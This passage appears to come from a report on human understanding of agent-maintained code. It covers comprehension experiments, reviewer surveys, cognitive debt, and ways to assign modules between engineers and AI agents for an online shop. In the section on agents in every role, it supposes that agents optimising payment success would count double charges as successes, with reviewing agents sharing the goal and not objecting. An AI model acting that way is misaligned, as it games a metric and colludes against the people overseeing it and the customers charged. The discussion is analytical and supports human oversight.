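In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understood their own code. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files, and the other used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students did not know that they would later have to answer questions about their code.

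The agent's users finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on the questions. They could accept or reject each edit, and the agent summarised what it had done, but this did not make up for not writing the code. They did worse on three of the four types of question: which elements their code contained, which of two versions was theirs, and what a snippet was for. The exception was predicting how changing a snippet they were shown would affect the site's behaviour. People may therefore be able to predict the effect of a change to code they did not write if they have the relevant lines in front of them, though in a large module they would first have to find those lines.

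Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better, but because they had started with better code. After Balepur and colleagues controlled for that, the other group did better.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared code that the same people had written with and without AI. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one small Java method alone, wrote another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. An experimenter then planted faults in the two methods each participant had written and in a ready-made version of the third, and the participant had to find them.

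| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the chat model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The chat model reduced the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to 14 and a half, while the later search for faults took only 30 seconds longer. For programs this small, participants saved much more time than they lost, but they also missed more faults. Some of the advantage of writing code alone came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in code they had written alone, compared with 34% in code they had written with the model. They might remember little of either kind of code after six months of other work.

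Not all the evidence is negative. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people in which access to AI made no major difference to comprehension. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work with AI that had previously been beyond them. Developers also reported learning new skills. An engineer who could never have written a payments module may understand one better with an agent's help. But the survey relied on developers' own accounts and did not test what they had learned.

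The experiments lasted an hour or two and used models that are now old. Better models need fewer corrections, so their users might have even less reason to read the code. No experiment followed an engineer who was accountable for an agent's module over several months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the more general point that controlled studies can measure learning but not at the scale of real use, and that records of real use don't show what people learned.

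### What reviewers ask for before taking a change on

Reviewers already try to make sure somebody understands an AI-written change. Two papers from October 2026 report different parts of one survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, so they are not independent evidence. *Plausible Is Not Enough* compares the same respondents' answers about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written change | AI-written change |
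|---|---|---|
| They have checked enough once they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They have checked enough once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They would block a change if they could not verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership would make them pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Many of these people hold AI-written code to the second level of understanding, since a reviewer who has reasoned through the critical cases can predict how the change will behave. About a fifth would also rewrite part of the difficult logic themselves to check it, compared with 11.1% for human-written code.

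Before they start reading an AI-written change, two thirds of the respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) want passing tests, 56.9% want a clear description or statement of intent, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. One wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge." Nearly two thirds would postpone or skip a change with a vague, AI-generated description. Rahman and colleagues use "reviewability debt" to mean the work that falls on a reviewer when the rationale, the checks or the owner is missing.

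The respondents were particularly wary of refactoring, where the author claims that the code's behaviour will not change. If the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept such a change from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues caution that these differences may overstate the effect of AI authorship.

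People may also be stricter in a survey than at work. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% said reviewers regularly had the context to judge a change's wider effects, and few people could reason through every critical case without that context. Naming an owner doesn't guarantee that the owner understands the code. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and software merges it. Nearly half of respondents chose the person who requested the change, but that person may never have read it.

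### Cognitive debt

Storey calls a team's loss of shared understanding of its software "cognitive debt". She distinguishes it from technical debt, which is in the code, and from intent debt, the lack of written goals and reasons. In her example, a student team built a product quickly until, in the eighth week, simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

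In her account, a team is in debt when its members together no longer understand the system well enough to change it safely. Signs include changes with unexpected results, reluctance to change the code, newcomers who take a long time to become useful, and colleagues who have lost track of who knows what.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding available and the understanding that present or future work requires. The size of the debt therefore depends on the person's job. If the shop's web designer and the engineer accountable for the receipts module both know only what the module is specified to do, the designer has no debt and the engineer has a large one.

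The term is useful because passing tests and tidy code do not show that anyone understands the code. But what it describes has no agreed unit of measurement, and each warning sign can have another cause. For example, developers may avoid a module because its tests are slow. In the experiments, people understood code less well when AI had written it, which supports part of Storey's explanation. However, the experiments tested individuals, and her claim is about what happens to teams over time. Her evidence for that is the students' story and practitioners' reports.

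Asking engineers whether they understand a module measures their understanding only roughly. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues found faults faster in code they said they understood better, so their ratings were informative. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood their two programs equally well, although participants on average found fewer faults in the program they had written with AI.

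### Ways to keep a module legible

The easiest remedy is to have the agent explain its work. The results for the students who received summaries are discouraging. But every student who used the agent received them, so the experiment does not show how much the summaries helped. Explanations probably help more when the engineer questions them, as the developers with the highest quiz scores did. Storey warns that generated documentation can give the appearance of understanding without the substance. She recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write, which would quickly expose an engineer who had only skimmed the agent's summary.

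Prediction exercises test the second level directly. Before the team runs a change, the engineer writes down what customers will notice, which tests will fail and which other modules will behave differently. If nine changes in ten have no side effects, she can score 90% by always predicting none, so the team should include some changes that do have them. It should also give her the request rather than the relevant lines of code, because finding those lines is part of the job. Even if she gets all 20 of 20 predictions right, her true success rate could still be 84%, by the formula used above for repeated runs.

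None of these studies tested whether such exercises keep an engineer's understanding up to date. Oertel and colleagues cite related memory research in which people who stored information outside their heads did worse on a surprise test, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew about the test in advance. If the same holds for code, telling an engineer that exercises are coming would make her read more attentively.

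An engineer can test the third level by periodically repairing the module without AI. A colleague can plant a fault in a copy, as Oertel and colleagues did, and give her an afternoon to fix it. Her results with AI are a poor guide to how she would do without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted results were too high. People who tried harder to solve puzzles on their own improved more. This supports regular practice without AI, though puzzles are not software and people who seek help may differ from those who don't. An afternoon every three months would take about 16 hours a year per module, and nobody has tested whether that is often enough.

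A simpler design gives the engineer less to learn. Among the students who used the agent, those whose code was simpler understood it better, but simplicity may not be the cause, since stronger students may have asked for simpler code. A team could test whether simplicity helps by having agents build the same module in a simple and a more complex design, then timing engineers as they look for the same faults in each. The test would be worthwhile because code that agents maintain tends to grow more complex, even when developers tell the agents to keep it simple.

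The team can also limit how fast the module changes. If the engineer has five hours a week to read changes and each takes her 20 minutes, she can follow 15 a week. If the agent merges 40 a week, she falls behind by 25 a week and by 325 after three months. She has less than that to catch up on, because later changes replace earlier ones and she only needs to understand the current module. But if the agent keeps changing the design, she may never catch up. No study cited here tested such a limit. Seven of the developers Oertel and colleagues interviewed described a similar approach, saying they had started asking the model for smaller pieces of code.

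Limiting the agent's speed delays features, so it makes most sense for modules such as payments, where a mistake does more harm than a delay. For help pages, the team could let the agent work at full speed and accept that nobody follows every change.

### Whether asking the agent is enough

One reply is that an engineer doesn't need to keep a module in her head if she can ask the agent about it at any time. Storey reports a version of this view, that such understanding is often unnecessary because managers have always had to trust their teams. There is a good case for it. The agent can read the current code in minutes, while the engineer's memory goes out of date with every merge. Most details of a module never matter to her, and learning them in advance would waste time. In the small programs that Oertel and colleagues used, putting off understanding the code saved time overall.

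Asking the agent works well when the engineer knows what to ask and can check the answer. For example, she can test the agent's diagnosis of the duplicate receipts even if she didn't already know the cause.

Relying on asking fails when nothing prompts the engineer to ask. In the month when the billing module stopped sending some invoices, no error appeared and the clerk's list was empty, so she would have had no reason to ask. She might have become suspicious if she had known that the list normally had a few names on it. To recognise that something is wrong, she needs to know what the module is supposed to do and roughly how it normally behaves.

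It also fails when she can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The agent that explains the fault may have caused it, and may repeat the same misunderstanding in its explanation. The risks described above apply if she asks a second agent, or asks about a decision whose reason nobody recorded.

Finally, the agent may be unavailable when she needs it. Balepur and colleagues give service outages and confidential work as examples. A shop can wait a few hours for the agent to come back if a receipt is laid out wrongly, but not if customers are being charged twice. Only modules whose faults can't wait need someone who can repair them without the agent.

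A team can test whether asking an agent is enough by repeating the repair exercise with the agent available and having it give a wrong explanation in some trials. If an engineer repairs the module when the agent's explanation is right, and uses a test to reject the explanation when it is wrong, she can safely rely on asking while the agent is available. If she also accepts wrong explanations, she needs more practice at tracing faults before she can take responsibility for the module.

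## Dividing modules, interfaces and reviews between people and agents

An engineer can keep up with only a few agent-maintained modules well enough to explain them, because doing so takes regular work. So a company has to decide which modules its people will understand and what agents will do in each. The table shows four ways to arrange this for the online shop's payments module.

| Arrangement | Who understands the module | Where the chain can break | Who defends the module |
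|---|---|---|---|
| A human owner with an agent assistant | The owner | She is away, or has left so much to the agent that she no longer knows the code. | The owner |
| An agent maintainer with a named human | The agent, with its notes, and a person who can explain the module | She falls behind and accepts a wrong explanation. | The named person, if the company gave her time to keep up |
| People holding the interfaces and agents the interiors | A person knows what the module promises, and agents work out how it does it. | A fault lies inside the module. | The interface owner, but only for what the module promises |
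| Agents in every role | Perhaps no person | The goals and tests leave something out. | Whoever set the goals and tests, though she may be unable to explain a failure |

An urgent fault shows how they differ, because nobody has time to learn the module while customers are losing money. Suppose customers start finding two charges for one purchase on a Friday evening. That afternoon, somebody changed the orders module to repeat a payment request if it gets no answer within five seconds, but the payments module treats every request as a new purchase. Both modules pass their tests because nobody had decided what a repeated request means. Reverting the change would stop the double charges, but the shop would still have to refund its customers and give each purchase a number so that the payments module can recognise a repeat.

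### A human owner with an agent assistant

OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a 2025 guide for engineering managers, lists what engineers should delegate to agents, review and own in each phase of the work. During an incident, for example, agents should search the logs, identify suspect changes and propose emergency fixes. Engineers should check the diagnosis and approve the repair. They should also make the critical decisions, especially if the fault is unlike earlier ones or the model's confidence is low.

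On Friday evening, the agent finds pairs of requests five seconds apart and lists the day's changes. The payments owner knows that her module charges for every request, so she recognises the cause and has the orders team withdraw its change. If she is on a plane, her colleagues may take much longer to interpret the same list.

A module's owner may also lose her knowledge of it gradually. Owners used to learn their modules by writing code, tests and documentation, but OpenAI, which sells the agent it recommends, advises engineers to delegate the first drafts of all three. Its guide also tells engineers to read each change and understand its implications, but gives no evidence of how well they do this.

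### An agent maintainer with a named human

In this arrangement the agent makes the changes and answers colleagues' questions, and a named engineer must be able to explain the module. Ten minutes after the first complaint about double charges, the agent proposes that the payments module ignore a second charge of the same amount to the same card within a minute. That would stop the double charges, but a customer who bought two gift cards of the same value in that time would get the second one for free.

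An engineer who knows the module would reject this fix and have the change to orders withdrawn. One who has fallen behind on the module might approve it, since the agent's explanation of the double charges is correct. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) cites a study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

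Melo proposes that agents state what their repairs assume. In her invented example, an agent fixes failing refunds in a payment service and asks the developer to confirm that no caller has a good reason to leave out the payer's identity. The shop's agent would have to state that it assumes nobody buys the same thing twice within a minute. An engineer could reject that assumption without reading any code, but the agent has to notice it first.

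### People holding the interfaces and agents the interiors

One engineer could be responsible for the interface between the orders and payments modules, while agents write the code on both sides. This arrangement suits Friday's fault because the missing decision concerns the interface. She can see the problem in the requests, have the change withdrawn and decide how purchase numbers will work. She needs to read little code to do this, so she can look after more modules than an owner who has to know the code inside them.

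She would have more trouble with a fault inside the payments module, such as one that overcharges customers who pay in yen. She could show that the amounts were wrong but not why. Until an agent found the cause, she could only restore an earlier version or stop accepting yen. If the company wants someone to explain such failures, it has to assign a person to the module's internal code as well.

The teams may also disagree about the repair. Suppose the orders manager wants to keep repeating requests over the weekend because the shop would otherwise lose sales whenever payments are slow. Wang and Liu classify organisations by who may accept the risk that remains after all the checks. If there is a single final authority, the head of engineering can overrule the payments owner, but if there are several independent authorities, the change can't go in until the payments owner also accepts the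 risk.

Even when several approvals are required, the approvers aren't independent if one manager can overrule them all. A single authority can probably decide faster outside working hours, but independent approvers make it harder for one team to impose a risk on another. Wang and Liu present their classification as a theory that still needs testing.

### Agents in every role

In February 2026, Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI described a project close to this arrangement in *Harness Engineering* (unrelated to the study of the same title cited earlier). Over five months, a team of three engineers, later seven, had OpenAI's agent Codex build a product with about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand.

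The team merged about 1,500 pull requests. Human review was optional, and agents reviewed one another's work and often merged their own pull requests. The engineers set priorities, turned users' comments into acceptance criteria and checked the results. By the end, an agent could reproduce a bug, fix it, test the fix and merge it, asking a person only when it needed human judgement.

The engineers kept strict control of the structure. They divided each area of the product into fixed layers, and automated checks rejected any code that broke the rules for dependencies between layers. Within those limits, agents could write the code as they liked. But they copied bad patterns, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote down its principles and had agents regularly look for violations. People could review most of the resulting repairs in under a minute.

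Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but there was no second team to compare with. He also writes that nobody yet knows whether such a design stays coherent over several years.

Lopopolo uses "legible" to mean that future agents can understand the code, and he doesn't report whether any engineer could explain a given part of it. He justifies merging with few checks by arguing that agents can correct mistakes with little effort, while waiting holds up the work. That makes sense for a trial product used by hundreds of people, mostly inside the company. But if a payments module overcharged customers, somebody would still have to refund them after an agent had corrected the code. OpenAI's own guide for companies in general leaves the final review and the merge to engineers.

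If agents held every role, they might stop the double charges on Friday evening, before anyone at the shop had read a complaint. But if their goal were to raise the share of payment requests that succeed, each double charge would count as two successes. The reviewing agents would have the same goal, so they might not object. On Monday, the person who set the goal could explain why she chose it, but perhaps not why the shop charged people twice.

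*Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, suggests that the tools and rules around agents should direct human effort to where it matters most, but need not remove it.

### Knowing whom to ask when the expert is an agent

Repairing payments code depends on somebody knowing whom to ask about it. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), Hopf and colleagues argue that people add an AI agent to a group's transactive memory, its shared understanding of who knows what, once the agent has shown it can do a task well enough.

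For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work. These users had learned what the AI was good at, but it recognised their expertise only within a single conversation, and they had to start every exchange. Many of the examples involved pasting text or code into a chat, so an agent with a project memory may retain more information about its colleagues.

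Suppose the payments agent has a note that every request counts as a purchase. A human owner who heard at lunch that the orders team planned to repeat requests would probably object. The agent can't object unless somebody asks it or the software shows it the change. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* raises the same problem in hospitals, where staff may never get information an AI holds if they don't know to ask for it. The shop could have the payments agent check every change to modules that call the payments module.

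A hospital simulation comes closer to the conditions of an urgent fault. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 45 teams of four intensive-care doctors and nurses treating a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that adjusted itself to the patient. In the better-performing half of the teams, staff who had just consulted the ventilator suggested a new diagnosis more often than chance would explain. The other teams consulted it about as often, but the link between consulting it and suggesting a new diagnosis was too weak to rule out chance. An expert system may therefore help only teams that can interpret its output. The study was observational, and a ventilator can't explain its actions as a coding agent can.

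People who use AI can still talk to their colleagues. Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Joins the Team!*, surveyed 152 software professionals. Those who chose more carefully which tasks to give an AI also consulted colleagues more often, and people who consulted colleagues more often reported less fragmented knowledge in their teams. The effects were small, and the indirect link from AI use to less fragmented knowledge was not statistically significant. The causation may also run the other way, with teams that talk a lot using AI more carefully as a result.

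Someone also has to keep the list of experts current. *Hivemind* (2026) says this upkeep is the main reason such systems have not spread beyond small, stable teams. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could track who knows what, while people sign off on important decisions. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* warns that people may rely on such help so much that they remember less themselves.

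In a team of people and agents, the list of modules should show who is accountable for each module, the agent's notes on it, and the date when the accountable person last explained it or found a fault planted in it. An agent can update the list after each such test.

### Twenty modules and five people

Suppose the team has 20 modules and five engineers, and each engineer can keep up a working understanding of four modules. That is enough for one engineer per module, but whenever someone is on holiday, four modules have nobody available who understands them. Giving each of the five most dangerous modules a second engineer would take 25 assignments, and the team can cover only 20.

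Then agents start changing the code faster. If an engineer has ten hours a week to follow changes and each takes her 20 minutes, she can follow 30. The number of modules she can keep up with is

30 / (changes per module per week).

At 7.5 changes per module she can follow four modules, and at ten only three. So an increase of a third reduces the team to 15 places and leaves five modules with nobody. If the shop still wanted two people for each dangerous module, those would take ten places, leaving five for the other 15 modules. The formula overestimates how many modules an engineer can follow, because she also needs time to practise on each one, however slowly it changes.

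The shop has several ways to close the gap.

| Choice | What it would take | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More people | Seven engineers to cover every module once, or nine to cover the dangerous ones twice | Salaries, and time for newcomers to learn their modules |
| Slower change | A limit of 7.5 changes per module per week, which restores 20 places | Features arrive later, and there is still no reserve. |
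| Simpler modules | Changes that take 15 minutes to follow instead of 20, which also restores 20 places | Somebody has to keep simplifying what agents write. |
| Fewer modules | Retiring five modules | Customers lose features. Merging modules doesn't help unless it leaves less to understand. |
| Knowing only the interfaces of low-risk modules | Less time for each of those modules | Nobody can trace a fault inside them without an agent. |

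Suppose that knowing only a module's interface takes a third of a place. The shop can then use ten of its 15 places to have two people understand each dangerous module, and the other five to cover the interfaces of the remaining 15 modules. Each engineer would have two dangerous modules and three interfaces. If one engineer were away, every dangerous module would still have someone who understood it. If two were away, five of the ten possible pairs of absent engineers would leave one dangerous module with nobody who understood it.

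The drawback is that no person could explain how 15 of the 20 modules work inside. If the shop also slowed down changes enough to restore 20 places, it could keep seven of those 15 fully legible and would know only the interfaces of the other eight. The plan is sensitive to the assumption that an interface takes a third of a place, which is a guess. If an interface took half a place, the five spare places in the faster-moving shop would cover only ten interfaces. A company could replace the guess by recording how long its engineers spend on each module.

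### Independent verification and responsible charge

Aviation has long matched the amount of checking to the harm a fault could do. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, each piece of software has a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its faults could have. The level determines how many objectives apply and how many of them require independent verification, according to Rapita Systems, a supplier to the industry.

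| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

For these objectives, the person who verifies an item can't be its author. According to *DAL A*, an online text about the standard's previous version, an automated tool can sometimes replace the independent person, but the tool must then be qualified. Qualifying an AI reviewer would be hard because it may judge the same change differently on different days. A new session of the agent that wrote the code would not be fully independent.

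Independent verification might not have prevented Friday's fault. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, set out the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit, and observed that this reasoning relies heavily on the requirements for the whole system and on a separate safety process. The shop had no requirement covering repeated requests, so someone comparing the payments module with its requirements would have found nothing wrong.

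Licensed engineers in the United States have a stricter personal duty. In North Carolina, for example, they may put their seal on a plan only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applies this duty to AI in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The engineer must control the work both during the process and at the end, and keep detailed records. She must also be able to answer questions about the decisions and to reproduce the output without the AI.

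Other bodies take a similar view. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes on a national position statement that requires independent checks and forbids engineers to use AI for work outside their competence. The statement is not law or a formal rule in Idaho. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) also holds that the licensed engineer remains responsible for engineering decisions, however AI is used.

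Most software developers don't need such a licence, but a company could apply the North Carolina standard to its own modules. A human owner could meet it, but a named human could do so only if she directed the agent's work and could rebuild the module without it. An interface owner who did not know the interior would fail, as would a team with agents in every role. Because each person would have to be able to rebuild every module she owned, she might manage only one or two. The standard therefore makes sense only for the most dangerous modules.

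### Rules for assigning modules

The choice of arrangement depends on how much harm a failure would do, how easily someone other than the author can check the work, how quickly the team can undo the damage, and how much necessary knowledge is not written down. These considerations suggest six rules. Evidence supports some of them, but no study has tested the whole set.

| Rule | Tested or proposed |
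|---|---|
| Have two people understand any module whose failure would do serious harm. | Proposal. Studies of the truck factor show the danger of relying on one person, but did not test this remedy for modules that agents maintain. |
| Let an agent maintain a module if an independent check can show that it works. | Partly tested. The port of Bun and Carlini's compiler had existing programs to compare with, but neither project covered years of maintenance. |
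| Let agents merge changes alone only if the team can undo the effects. | Partly tested. Meta merges low-risk changes automatically, but did not compare this with human review in a randomised trial. |
| Have a person hold any interface that depends on unwritten agreements. | Partly tested. Agents in Muku's experiment chose wrongly without a recorded decision, but nobody has compared people and agents as interface owners. |
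| Have someone other than the author verify the work. | Established practice in aviation. There is little evidence that a second AI model is independent enough. |
| Require the accountable person to explain the module without the agent. | A duty for licensed engineers in North Carolina, but a proposal for most software. |

Applied to the online shop, the rules might give the following result.

| Module | Harm | Checking | Undoing the damage | Unwritten knowledge | Arrangement |
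|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Severe | Hard in rare cases | Slow, because of refunds | Some | A human owner and a second person who understands the module |
| Billing | Severe | Hard, since a missing invoice causes no error | Slow | A lot, including what the clerk does | The same |
| Sales tax | Severe | Easy, with worked examples of the correct tax | Slow once invoices are out | Little | An agent maintainer and two people who can explain the module |
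| Receipts | Moderate | Fairly easy | Impossible for e-mails already sent | Some | An agent maintainer with a named human |
| Product search | Slight | Fairly easy | Quick | Little | A person holding the interface and agents the interior |
| Help pages | Slight | Easy | Quick | Little | Agents in every role |

A team should not average the answers, because that would let easy checking cancel out severe harm. In the sales tax module, easy checking is a reason to let an agent do the maintenance, but the shop still needs people who can explain a wrong tax bill. The answers can also change, so an agent could take over more of the billing module if the clerk's procedure becomes a written contract test.

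The shop could test its choices by planting Friday's fault in a copy of its software and having teams handle it under different arrangements. It would measure how long the double charges continued and whether the repair blocked genuine purchases. The following Monday, it would ask each team's accountable person to explain, without the agent's help, what had happened.
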